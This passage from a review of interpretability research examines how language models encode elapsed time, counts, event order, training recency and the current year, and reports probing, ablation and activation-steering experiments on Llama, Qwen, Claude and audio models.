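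| Sentence | Language timer | Topic timer |
|---|---|---|
| The mountain is high. | 2 | 0 |
| Der Fluss ist breit. | 0 | 1 |
| Der Stein ist grau. | 1 | 2 |
| Der Wald ist dunkel. | 2 | 3 |
| The chair is heavy. | 0 | 0 |
| The lamp is bright. | 1 | 1 |

Zhang and Marin-Llobet left out the sentences where the topic timer is 3, so each timer has three values and a random guess is right a third of the time. Every combination of values is about equally common, so one timer's value can't be inferred from the other's.

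They recorded the activation at the last token of each sentence, in the middle layer of ten models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Before training a linear classifier, they subtracted each document's average activation and any smooth trend over the course of the documents. The classifier identified the language timer 84 to 96% of the time and the topic timer 40 to 53% of the time, depending on the model. The topic signal is weak but above chance in every model.

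To find where each timer is encoded, they averaged the activations for each of its three values. Three points define a plane, which they call the timer's centroid plane, and removing that plane from the activations erases the differences between the averages. They then trained a new classifier on what remained, because the old one might fail merely from being given altered inputs. They used separate documents to fit the plane, train the classifier and test it. These are the average accuracies over the ten models:

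| | Language timer | Topic timer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 89.7% | 48.6% |
| Language plane removed | 42.6% | 48.1% |
| Topic plane removed | 88.8% | 39.9% |

Removing the language plane takes away 84% of the language classifier's advantage over chance, while removing the topic plane takes away only 1.6%. Removing the topic plane takes away 57% of the topic timer's advantage, while removing the language plane takes away 2.8%.

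The two planes overlap in the information they hold. The smaller angle between them averages 54 degrees, compared with about 80 for unrelated planes in the same 100-dimensional space. A classifier given only the topic plane reads the language timer at 17 percentage points above chance, compared with 44 points for the language plane and about 11 for a plane fitted to shuffled labels. Removing the topic plane does little harm to reading the language timer because the rest of the activation contains the same information. The removal test therefore measures how much a classifier can recover without a plane, which may differ from how much the plane contains.

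The pattern also appears with more than three values and in natural text. When schedules were long enough for the timer to take 51 values, a probe's predictions still had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the true timer, and about four dimensions held most of the differences between the averages. In 3,000 human-written conversations, classifiers could identify how many utterances had passed since someone expressed an emotion and since the most common type of utterance last occurred.

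### A changed timer and an unchanged prediction

Zhang and Marin-Llobet then edited the timers. To change a timer from 1 to 2, they added the difference between the average activations for those values. The classifier predicted the new value in 94.2% of cases, compared with 6.6% when they added a random vector of the same length. A high rate is not very surprising, because the classifier had learned to separate groups of activations whose averages differ by almost exactly this vector. The result does show that the averages carry over to new documents.

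The harder test is whether the edit changes the text that the model expects. If a model has picked up the schedule, it should expect a switch two sentences after the last one when the language switches every three sentences, but not when it switches every four. Let $s_k(e)$ be the log odds of a next sentence in the other language, relative to its translation in the current language, when switches come every $k$ sentences and the last one was $e$ sentences ago. Zhang and Marin-Llobet measured

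$$D = \left[s_3(2) - s_4(2)\right] - \left[s_3(1) - s_4(1)\right]$$

The first bracket compares the schedules when a switch is due in only one of them. The second subtracts any difference between the schedules when no switch is due in either. $D$ was positive in all ten trained models and ranged from 1.78 to 4.14, which multiplies the odds of a switch by between 6 and 63. An untrained model scored −3.79, so the documents can produce a sizeable contrast even without training. This makes the exact sizes hard to interpret, but all ten trained models differ from zero in the correct direction, which is still good evidence that they follow the schedule.

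Rearranging the formula gives a useful benchmark for the edit:

$$D = \left[s_3(2) - s_3(1)\right] - \left[s_4(2) - s_4(1)\right]$$

Reading one more sentence, which moves the timer from 1 to 2, raises the log odds of a switch by roughly two to four more under the three-sentence schedule than under the four-sentence one. If the edit had the same effect as reading that sentence, it should change the log odds by about the same amount.

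Moving the language timer from 1 to 2 changed the log odds by at most 0.025 in any model. The average change was 0.005, compared with 0.009 for an equally long push along the topic timer, which should not affect the language. Subtracting the topic effect from the language effect gives values between −0.033 and 0.029, positive in five of the ten models. Halving the strength gave the same pattern. The largest effect of any kind, −0.101, came from a random push.

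Zhang and Marin-Llobet tested no other change to the language timer for its effect on the output. They made this one in a single layer at a single token. They also did not test whether editing the topic timer changes which topic the model expects next. So the result is strong evidence that this edit is not enough to make a model expect a switch, but much weaker evidence that models do not use the timer.

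### Counting towards a limit

Editing a model's running count can work very well when the model has to stop at a particular length. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in text of fixed width. Predicting a line break requires the number of characters on the current line, the line width and the length of the next word. None of these numbers appears in the model's input, which consists only of tokens.

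A linear probe can predict the character count from activations after layer 1 with an $R^2$ of 0.985. But when Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve rather than a straight line. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variation in these averages.

The bends are useful because attention compares tokens by multiplying vectors. If a model stored the count $i$ and the line width $k$ as plain numbers along a single line, the comparison would yield something like $i \times k$, which keeps growing as the line fills up and doesn't peak near the end. Now suppose that both lie on a circle, at angles $i\theta$ and $k\theta$. An attention head can rotate one of them by a fixed angle $\varepsilon\theta$ before comparing them, and the result is

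$$\cos\left((k - i - \varepsilon)\theta\right)$$

This is largest when $\varepsilon$ characters remain, whatever the line's width. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do something similar with the real, more complicated curves. When the current line is almost full, these heads attend to the previous line break, where the model keeps the line width. One such head gives similar outputs at 5 and 17 characters from the end, so the model combines several heads with different offsets.

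The researchers tested the curve in two ways. Ablating the subspace of the character count did much more damage than ablating a random subspace, but mainly where the next token was a line break. General damage would probably have affected other predictions too. They also edited the count on a line of 42 characters, in text about 50 characters wide, where the next word was "aluminum" and did not fit. They subtracted the average activation for the original count and added the average for another:

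$$x' = x - \mu_{42} + \mu_c$$

Changing the count in this way changed whether the model broke the line, even when the change was confined to the six-dimensional subspace. This is nearly the same operation as the timer edit, but it covered three neighbouring early layers and the last two tokens, with the second-to-last token adjusted so that the two counts agreed.

The researchers also disrupted the count by changing the text instead of editing activations. Some of the heads that count characters from the previous line break also respond to "@@", which marks positions in computer-generated lists of changes to code. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum passage drew the heads' attention away from the line break, and the model no longer predicted a new line. Most of the 180 other character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect. This experiment avoids the worry about unnatural activations because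 the model was processing ordinary input.

#### Stopping at a given length

A similar mechanism operates in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) gave the model instructions such as "Write a 10-word sentence ending in the word 'telescope'". They replaced the activation at "-word" with the one from a prompt that asked for a shorter sentence, and checked whether the model now favoured the specified final word at the shorter length.

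It did, but only if they made the replacement between about layer 4 and layer 18 of the model's 80 layers. After layer 18, the effect almost disappeared. Three attention heads in that layer read the target length from the "-word" token, and their combined output grows as the sentence approaches its target. Length information that remains at the "-word" token after layer 18 no longer affects when the sentence ends. Similarly, replacing a song's release year at its title stops working in the later layers of Llama-2.

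The model can also infer the target length from earlier strings. Dunefsky and colleagues gave it two random strings of 30, 40 or 50 characters and replaced the activations at their closing marks with those from strings of 10 to 24 characters. The model then usually predicted that a third string would end near the shorter length, almost as accurately as when the prompt contained the shorter strings. The activations at the closing marks must therefore carry enough information to set the length.

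Because these edits replace whole activations, they show where the length is available but not which directions carry it. The evidence on directions is observational. In the three heads, the vectors for target length and current position lie on similar curves, which mostly line up when the position equals the target, as in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Dunefsky and colleagues also picked out the heads by the size of their outputs, not by ablating them. They searched ordinary text for places where these outputs were large and found the ends of tweets, DNA sequences and table cells, which fits the idea of a general countdown.

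Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, trained linear probes to predict how many tokens remained before the end of a model's answer. On school mathematics problems, the probe for Llama-3.1-8B was off by 37 tokens on average, compared with 70 for always guessing the median. Adding more of the probe's direction in layer 24 made the answers steadily longer, and subtracting it made them shorter. Merzouk and colleagues chose this layer and the range of strengths after trying three layers, so the result doesn't show that changing the length this way would work at any layer.

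#### A count that does not reach the answer

A model can also encode a count and still output the wrong number. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) had five small models count how many times a word appeared in a list. For ten copies of "apple", Llama-3.2-1B output 8, although a linear probe recovered the true count with an $R^2$ above 0.99 from every layer after the input. Venkatesh traced this wrong answer to one feedforward block near the end of the model, and ablating that block changed the answer.

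He concludes that the block overwrites a correct count, but the evidence is thin. His probe used 13 prompts that differed only in the number of repeated words, so the count rose with the position of the last token, and the probe may have detected prompt length instead of the count. Just before the block, the model's leading answer was 12, not the correct 10. The block clearly helps produce the 8, but it may be replacing one wrong answer with another.

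### Which event came first

Questions about order require less precise information about time, because the model only has to compare two positions. In *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models*, Pink, Vo and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B and 70B the whole text of *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*, a detective novel, followed by two 50-word passages from it, and asked which came first. The models were near chance for passages that were close together and right at least 70% of the time for those far apart. The same was broadly true of 97 people who had recently finished the book.

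To test whether the models worked out the order from the plot, Pink and colleagues cut the novel into blocks of four sentences and shuffled them. Accuracy hardly changed, so the models seem to rely on where a passage appeared in the prompt rather than on the plot.

They then looked for an attention head that carries this position. For each head, they ran a long list of random nouns through the model and found the direction along which the head's vectors varied most. They kept that direction fixed and checked whether it put passages from other documents in the right order. One head stood out in each model, in layer 8 of the smaller model and layer 14 of the larger one. When the question repeats a passage, this head attends back to where the passage first appeared and copies a signal of its position into the question.

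Removing that one direction from the head's output, only at the tokens of the two repeated passages, lowered accuracy by 10 to 15% in both models, to near chance. In the 8B model, the researchers repeated the test for every head, and only this one was necessary for good performance. Multiplying the signal by 1.75 raised the 8B model's accuracy by up to 9%. The researchers used random directions as a control. The improvement is especially convincing because damaging a model can easily lower its accuracy but is unlikely to raise it.

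The head may matter more in longer texts. In a small further test, the 8B model had to put four passages in order. Removing the head reduced the rank correlation with the true order from 0.31 to 0.11 when the text had 25,000 words, but only from 0.63 to 0.54 when it had 500. The model probably has other ways to recover the order over short distances.

#### Order in sound recordings

Primus and Widmer (2026), in *On Temporal Binding in Large Audio Language Models*, studied a similar question in three models that take recordings as well as text. They made pairs of recordings with the same two sounds in opposite orders, such as footsteps before a vacuum cleaner and footsteps after it, and asked the models whether one sound came before or after the other.

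Swapping activations between the two recordings shows how the information moves through the layers. In the early layers, swapping the audio activations changes the answer. In the middle layers, swapping only the activations at the sound names in the question has a large effect. In later layers, the effect shifts to the final token, where the model produces its answer.

To steer the models, Primus and Widmer took the activations at a sound's name, removed what was specific to the type of sound, and averaged the rest for each 2.5-second stretch of a recording. The averages lie on a curve from early to late that matches a sound's relative position in the recording better than its time in seconds. They adapted this method from Kang and colleagues, who used it for left and right in images and report a similar result for time in video models.

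In real household recordings, pushing a sound's name along the curve flipped 82%, 84.2% and 70.7% of the answers that the push opposed. It left unchanged 99.5% of the answers that already agreed with it. Primus and Widmer give no results for random pushes, and this comparison matters because random vectors reversed many answers in the image experiment. But random damage would not explain why pushes towards the beginning favoured "before" and pushes towards the end favoured "after".

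The same edits did not reliably change the models' answers when the models were asked at what second a sound began. In two of the models, pushing towards the end had little effect, but pushing towards the beginning sometimes made late answers much earlier. One of these two models switched to 0 seconds, which was already its answer more than half the time.

The precision of the answers helps explain this. Even a nonlinear probe reading the activation at a sound's name misses the middle of the sound by about 3.5 to 4 seconds, while two of the models give the start of a sound to within about 2 seconds on average. The tasks and recordings differ, but these models probably have a more precise source of timing than the curve. A model can evidently use one representation of time to judge whether a sound came before or after another and a different one to judge when it occurred, so whether it uses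 an encoded time depends on the question.

### Why the timer edit may have failed

Zhang and Marin-Llobet edited the timer at the end of a sentence, which is a sensible token because the model predicts the first word of the next sentence there. Their choice of layer, always the middle one, is more doubtful. Dunefsky and colleagues found that length information stopped mattering at its original token less than a quarter of the way through the model, and Gurnee and colleagues edited the character count in early layers. By the middle layer, the model might already have used the timer to predict what comes next, or it might do so later from information at other tokens.

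The model may also have backup copies of the timer information. The edit changed the timer only at the end of one sentence, so later attention heads could still attend to the last switch in the earlier, unedited sentences. The successful edits left less contradictory information. Gurnee and colleagues adjusted two tokens together, Dunefsky and colleagues replaced both closing marks, and Pink and colleagues removed the position signal at every token of both passages.

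A wrong direction is less likely here than with an ordinary probe, but averaging over both languages can cancel the signal that most directly affects the output. A model that expects a switch should favour German after an English sentence and English after a German one. Suppose the activation encodes the expected language along one direction, with German at +1 and English at −1. Two sentences after a switch, the values would be +1 in English passages and −1 in German ones, for an average of 0. One sentence after a switch, the signs would be reversed and the average would again be 0. The displacement from one sentence to two would therefore contain none of this signal. Line breaks do not have this problem, because the model should predict the same token after a full line whatever the text is about. Computing separate displacements for English and German sentences would avoid the cancellation.

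It is also possible that the models don't use the timer at all. Zhang and Marin-Llobet fitted a single plane to six kinds of event, including changes of language, speaker label and punctuation, and this plane recovered 78.5% of the signal in the planes fitted to each kind separately. The shared plane might reflect a general trace of recent change that fades over the following sentences. A classifier could decode elapsed time from such a trace even if the model predicted the next switch by matching the current passage to earlier ones.

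Most of the successful edits followed a search through layers, heads or features. Gurnee and colleagues report that their first attempt, which used only probes and patching, went badly. They had looked for a mixture of the character count and the line width, had not expected to find the width only at line breaks, and had started with one-dimensional probes. A single unsuccessful edit in a layer chosen in advance is therefore weak evidence that a quantity is unused.

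Replacing the whole activation would narrow down the explanations. A researcher could insert the activation from the end of an English sentence two sentences after a switch at the end of an English sentence one sentence after a switch, using documents with the same schedule. If doing this in the middle layer raised the odds of German, that layer would contain the information and the displacement must have missed it. If it worked only in later layers, the model must compute its prediction of the next language after the middle layer. The next step would then be to edit the earlier sentences from which the model could still recover the schedule.

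## When a model learned something, and which year it answers from

A model goes through training once, as one long sequence, and its input doesn't include the point in training at which a fact appeared. Nor does it include today's date unless someone supplies it. Probes can still estimate roughly how recently a small model learned about a person from its activations, but nobody has shown that the model uses this signal. Other experiments have changed the year a model answers from, and a few have traced part of that process to particular attention heads.

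### Learning in a known order

Researchers usually don't know the order in which a model saw its training data, so for *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger set the order themselves. They replaced the names of 16,000 famous people with random aliases, such as "sjdhf" or "prickly cyan mouse", and used four questions and answers about each person's life. They split the people into six groups of about 2,600 and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on one group after another, with five passes through each.

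They then gave the model a question it had not seen in training, such as what an alias means, and recorded the activation at the last token in layer 13 of 16. A linear probe learned to distinguish two groups from these activations, and they tested it on people it had not been fitted to. This is how often it was right, where a guess would be right half the time, for every pair of groups:

| | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Group 5 | Group 6 |
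|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 52% | 59% | 71% | 84% | 91% |
| Group 2 | | 53% | 65% | 80% | 90% |
| Group 3 | | | 55% | 73% | 85% |
| Group 4 | | | | 62% | 78% |
| Group 5 | | | | | 62% |

The design avoids the main problem with probes for places and dates. The aliases are random and the groups are alike, so a probe cannot identify the group from spelling or word associations. Probe accuracy stayed at 50% on a model without the fine-tuning and on a model that had learned all six groups mixed together.

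The often-quoted accuracy of about 90% applies only to groups far apart in training. If each group's readings along the probe's direction form a bell curve of the same width, an accuracy of $A$ means that the averages of two groups are

$$d = 2\,\Phi^{-1}(A)$$

standard deviations apart, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. On this measure, group 6 is 0.6 from group 5, 1.5 from group 4, 2.1 from group 3, 2.6 from group 2 and 2.7 from group 1. The two newest groups are therefore about six times as far apart as the two oldest. This looks more like a trace that fades with further training than a date stamp on each memory.

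The groups' average activations also fall in the right order along a line, at least in a suitably chosen plane. Four separate fine-tuning runs with different aliases produced nearly parallel lines, so Krasheninnikov and colleagues suspect that the direction already existed in the pretrained model. They found similar results in small Qwen2.5 models and, with a lighter form of fine-tuning, in Llama-3.1-8B, where the probe distinguished the first group from the last about 85% of the time.

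### Recency, familiarity and confidence

The signal roughly tracks how recently the model was trained on a group. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the model again on an earlier group, that group's average moved to the most recent end of the line. But training on a group for 15 passes instead of five also moved its average toward that end, so the amount of training matters too. Aliases the model had never seen were at the opposite end. After 30 more passes through all six groups in mixed order, a new probe could still distinguish the first group from the last with 63% accuracy, although by then the model had seen both equally recently.

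The probe might work simply because the model is more confident about people it has seen recently, or because their activations are larger. To test this, the researchers chose the probe's training examples so that early and late people matched on six statistics of the activation, including its length. In a separate test, they matched seven statistics of the model's output scores, including how evenly it spread its predictions. In both tests, matching reduced accuracy more than random sampling did at only two of the last ten tokens. At another token, activations for early and late people had the same average length, 11.31, and the probe was still right about 70% of the time. Controlling for statistics from 20 sampled continuations of each prompt explained a little more of the probe's accuracy, lowering it by several percentage points at most tokens.

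These controls make it unlikely that activation size or the measured kinds of confidence fully explain the result, but they don't rule out familiarity in a broader sense. A direction that separates seen aliases from unseen ones also puts the six groups in the right order, so the probe may be detecting how well established a person is in the model's weights, with recency as one of the causes. The researchers raise a similar possibility.

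*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, by Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), shows that fine-tuning on a narrow subject also leaves a trace, biasing a model's activations strongly enough that simple tools can identify the subject. A general bias of this kind can't explain the recency result, because the probe compares people within a single model, and a shift that affected all of them equally would not separate the groups.

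The signal also seems to be tied to people more than to individual facts. In another experiment, every person appeared in two training stages, with different questions in each. Probes could identify the stage in which the model had seen a particular question only about 60% of the time, and mixed training removed even this weak signal. Krasheninnikov and colleagues ask whether a model could use recency to recognise beliefs implanted by fine-tuning it on synthetic documents. Their result suggests that this would be harder for a new claim about a familiar person than for facts about someone the model had never encountered.

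### Reporting the stage after fine-tuning

To test whether the model itself could use the signal, the researchers took a model trained in two stages and fine-tuned it to answer "Which training stage is this from?" about an alias. It answered correctly for 79.8% of the aliases left out of the fine-tuning.

This fine-tuning result shows that the model's own computations can access the information, but not that the model used it before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning supplies the correct answers and changes the weights until the model can produce them from something in its activations. This is much like fitting a probe, except that the model's own layers do the classifying. In the earlier two-axis example, the model answers from the noisy axis and ignores the precise one. A researcher could easily fine-tune it to answer from the precise axis, but that would not show which axis it used originally. Krasheninnikov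 and colleagues likewise say they cannot claim that models use the signal in ordinary operation.

A model might learn to use information about when it learned something if documents on the same topic tended to arrive close together in training. Recently learned facts would then be more likely to come up again, so favouring them would improve predictions. But this requires pretraining data in a non-random order, which the researchers consider less plausible.

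A test could train a model on conflicting facts, for example that the person behind an alias is an actor in one training stage and a painter in a later one. If shifting the model's activations along the recency direction changed which occupation it gave, while a shift of the same size in a random direction did not, the model's answers would at least be sensitive to the recency direction when facts conflict.

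### Events after the training cutoff

A training cutoff is the date at which a model's training data ends. Since probes can separate seen from unseen aliases, they might also separate events before the cutoff from events after it. That result would be harder to interpret, because the wording of a question about a real event can reveal the event's date. For example, if a question mentions 2025, any classifier can infer the date from the text alone.

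*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes how a probe trained to detect correct answers may only be detecting the training cutoff. This can happen when a test combines easy questions about events before the cutoff, nearly all of which the model gets right, with questions about later events, which it gets wrong. The remedy is to include obscure questions about events before the cutoff that the model also gets wrong. The paper also compares each probe with a classifier that uses only features of the prompt, such as its year, subject, length and keywords, and counts only the probe's margin over that classifier as evidence about the model.

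A probe for past and future events needs both precautions. Even if it beat the text classifier, it might be detecting whether an event is unfamiliar to the model rather than when it happened. The probe could give the same result for a 2015 event missing from the training data as for an event after the cutoff. Testing it on obscure past events would help show which of the two it detects.

### Newer facts and older answers

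A model can have learned a recent fact and still answer with an older one. Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024), in *Set the Clock*, measured this with 20,148 questions from Wikipedia tables, each with at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023. They compared every answer a model gave with the correct answer for each year. The training data for Llama-2 ended in September 2022, but the 70B model's answers best matched the correct answers for 2019.

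They then tried to move the model to a later year. One method was to add "as of year 2022, the answer is" to the question, along with five examples whose answers were right for that year. Another was to fine-tune the model on 2022 answers to other questions, with no mention of a year. The scores measure the overlap of words between the model's answer and the correct one, out of 100:

| Llama-2-70B | Score for 2021 | Score for 2022 | Best score for any year |
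|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 19.8 | 17.2 | 55.9 |
| Prompted for 2021 | 25.9 | 19.7 | 56.7 |
| Prompted for 2022 | 23.9 | 27.4 | 54.1 |
| Fine-tuned to 2021 | 29.2 | 20.8 | 56.7 |
| Fine-tuned to 2022 | 23.7 | 27.9 | 55.4 |

The last column scores each answer against the year it matches best. Fine-tuning to 2022 barely changes this score, but raises the score for 2022 by 62%. So fine-tuning mostly changed which answers the model gave, rather than how many had been correct at some time. High scores in this column are easier to get, since the test questions have about 17 different answers on average and an answer can match any of them. But prompting works almost as well as fine-tuning and doesn't alter the weights, which is good evidence that the model had already learned many of the 2022 facts.

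Zhao and colleagues also checked that the improvement didn't come from learning the test answers or the format. The training and test questions came from different Wikipedia pages, and the improvement was no larger for test questions that resembled the training questions. Fine-tuning on answers from random years did not make the model answer from a recent year.

#### Frequency or an internal date

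A model can give outdated answers without representing a wrong current date. Suppose the training text names a club's former manager 60 times and the new one 20 times. A model that follows these frequencies will name the former manager unless the question includes a year. Zhao and colleagues similarly suggest that the training data contained too little text about the most recent facts. This would also explain why fine-tuning to 2019 worked better than fine-tuning to 2022.

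After fine-tuning on one set of questions, the model also answered other questions as of the target year, though neither set mentioned a year. Frequency alone can't easily explain this, so some setting common to many questions must influence which period's answer the model gives. Fine-tuning to 2010 raised the model's score for that year to as much as 2.8 times the original, so the model didn't simply learn to prefer the newest answer. The experiments compared answers and did not examine activations, so the location of this setting in the model remains unknown.

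The year a model states might not match the year its facts come from. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) uses prompts such as "Current month: May. Current day: Sunday. Current year:", and varies the month and day so that a model can't rely on one memorised date. If fine-tuning a model to answer with facts from 2010 also made it complete such prompts with 2010, that would suggest the stated year and the choice of facts have a common source.

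### Attention heads for time-specific facts

When the prompt states the year, the model has to combine it with what it has learned about the subject. In *Does Time Have Its Place?*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025) looked for the components that do this in three chat models. They used prompts such as "In 2004, the president of South Korea was", estimated how much each connection in the model contributed to the right answer, and kept the important ones. They did the same for facts that don't change, such as the number of sides of a triangle.

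In Llama-2-7B, one attention head in layer 15 and another in layer 18 were important for nearly all the time-specific prompts and for none of the timeless ones. Park and colleagues call them temporal heads, and found one each in Qwen1.5-7B and Phi-3-mini. They then set these heads' outputs to zero. The first two columns of results give average performance as a probability in percent, and the last gives word overlap on general trivia questions:

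| Model | Time-specific facts | Timeless facts | Trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 29.7 → 25.6 | 61.8 → 61.7 | 55.4 → 54.9 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 22.4 → 19.8 | 62.7 → 62.6 | 49.7 → 49.5 |
| Phi-3-mini | 35.4 → 26.0 | 59.8 → 60.6 | 46.8 → 46.2 |

The damage is selective, and the ablation also shifted Llama-2's probability toward presidents from other years, as expected if the heads help match the year with the name. So the model relies on these heads to some extent when it recalls such facts, which the steering experiments on release years could not show.

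But Llama-2 keeps about 86% of its original performance without these heads, so they are only part of the mechanism. Park and colleagues found other heads that contribute to some of the time-specific prompts, and these may supply some of the missing information. Some loss was also expected, because Park and colleagues chose the removed heads for their importance to this kind of question. Removing heads that attend to another kind of opening phrase, such as "In France", would show how much of the effect is specific to time.

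There is some evidence that the heads do more than copy digits. They also contributed, though less, when the prompt used "In the year the Summer Olympics were held in Athens" instead of "In 2004". They did not appear in the circuits for timeless questions that contain numbers.

Ablating the heads had the greatest effect around changes of president, which Park and colleagues attribute to uncertainty at the boundaries between periods. That uncertainty could produce the pattern even if the heads contributed equally for every year. For example, if ablating them always lowered the log odds of the right name by 0.5, a probability of 95% would fall to 92%, while one of 50% would fall to 38%.

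#### Adding a head's output

Park and colleagues also tried to correct wrong answers. They averaged a head's output over prompts where the model was right about a given year, then added that average at the year token of a prompt where the model was wrong about the same year. In their example, the answer changed from Vladimir Putin to Dmitry Medvedev, who was president of Russia in 2009. They tried this with every head in the model, and the layer 18 head corrected the most answers.

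The paper's sample source prompt asks about South Korea's president in 2009. If the vector that corrected the Russian answer came only from such prompts, it must have strengthened the year rather than supplied the name. But a correction toward the year already in the prompt might only reinforce weak information about that year. A clearer test would add the head's output for 2004 to a prompt that says 2009. If the model then named the president from 2004, that would show the head's output controls the year.

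### Steering questions about the present

A question about the "current" president doesn't specify a year, but a researcher can try to supply one through the model's activations. *Temporal Alignment of Time Sensitive Facts with Activation Engineering* (2025) presents a method that runs phrases such as "the year is 2010" through the model, records the activations before a chosen layer, then scales and sums them. The method adds the resulting vector to the model's activations while the model answers a question with no year in it.

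*Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* (2026) tests a more selective method using a transcoder, a network that imitates a feedforward block but builds its output from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. For each year from 2020 to 2024, the study found about 40 features that reliably respond to it. Amplifying a year's features fivefold on questions with relative phrases did not effectively steer the model's answers toward that year.

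The paper offers three likely reasons. The intervention covered the whole prompt except its last two tokens, so it added the year to many tokens that would not normally carry one. It left the relative phrase in place, so the model received two conflicting cues about time. It also changed how the model represents time, but not how the model uses that information. Because the intervention was so broad, the result is weak evidence that models ignore the features. The release-year experiments on Llama-2 changed only the title's last token, and their results depended heavily on the layer. The successful edits of counts within a text were similarly targeted. A fairer test would amplify the features only at the word "current" and remove whatever that word contributes.

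### Judging the distance between years

If models have a default present, it might affect how they compare other years. In *The Other Mind*, Li, Yao and colleagues asked 12 models to rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524 on a scale from 0 to 1. They subtracted each rating from 1 to get a distance, and tested which formula predicted it best. One formula is the difference between the logarithms of the two years. Another measures from a reference year, which they fixed at 2025:

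$$d_{\text{ref}}(i,j) = \Big|\log|2025-i| \mp \log|2025-j|\Big|$$

The sign is minus for two years on the same side of 2025 and plus for years on opposite sides. The formula puts 1925 and 1975 as far apart as 2015 and 2020, because in both pairs one year is twice as far from 2025 as the other. This compression matches the Weber–Fechner law in human perception, by which people notice proportional differences more than absolute ones. Oddly, the formula also gives a distance of zero between 2024 and 2026, and it is undefined for 2025.

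As a control, the researchers repeated the task with the word "number" in place of "year". These are the $R^2$ scores for five of the larger models:

| Model | Years, plain logarithm | Years, distance from 2025 | Numbers, plain logarithm | Numbers, distance from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
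| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Most of these models treat years differently from other numbers, since changing one word changes which formula fits better. The evidence for a reference point in 2025 is weaker. The formula based on 2025 is the best predictor for six of the 12 models. No formula fits the two smallest Llama models, and the plain logarithm or a count of differing digits fits the rest better. In GPT-4o, the formula based on 2025 also works best for plain numbers, even though the current year has no bearing on them.

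Li and colleagues also estimated the reference point without assuming a formula, by looking for the period in which a model rated neighbouring years as least similar. The estimate was relatively clear for five models: 2010 for Llama-3.1-70B, 2011 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2012 for Qwen2.5-14B, 2020 for Qwen2.5-72B and 2024 for GPT-4o. These years are better described as the recent past than as the present. Their spread also suggests a simpler explanation, that models distinguish years best where the training text describes many different events. This would also explain why models rate future years as especially similar, since the text describes few specific events in them.

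### Neurons that follow the logarithm

To look for a mechanism, Li and colleagues gave ten of the models single years, labelled either "Year" or "Number", and recorded the activity of the feedforward neurons. They selected neurons that were much more active after "Year" than after "Number" for over 95% of the values. Roughly 0.7% to 1.7% of neurons met this criterion, mostly in the middle and later layers.

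In several models, the average activity of the 1,000 neurons with the strongest preference for "Year" over "Number" was lowest at one year and rose on either side of it. Selecting neurons by this preference alone didn't favour such a pattern. The researchers fitted the neurons' activity in each layer to the logarithm of the distance from 2025. In layer 71 of Qwen2.5-72B, this accounted for 75.6% of the variation for past years. But 75.6% comes from the best layer, and the researchers fitted past and future years separately, which makes a good fit easier to get.

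The evidence linking these neurons to the similarity ratings is only correlational. The neurons' activations and the ratings both change most quickly near the recent past, but the researchers did not ablate or steer the neurons to see whether the ratings changed. They also recorded the activations while the model read one year, but collected the ratings from prompts with two.

That resemblance could come from the text. The researchers measured the similarity between years in three embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. The reference formula predicted those similarities with an $R^2$ between 0.52 and 0.64, about as well as it predicted the best-fitting language models' ratings. Embedding models are themselves neural networks, so they measure text statistics less directly than GloVe does. Still, if the training text makes recent years more distinct, it could shape both the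 neurons and the ratings without the neurons causing the ratings.

A first test would be to ablate the neurons while a model compares two years. If the neurons produce the reference point, the model's ratings for years should become more like its ratings for plain numbers, and ablating equally active neurons with no preference for years should not have this effect. A more specific test would be to set the neurons to their normal activity for a different year, such as 1900 in place of 2000, and check whether the model then rates 2000 as though it were 1900.
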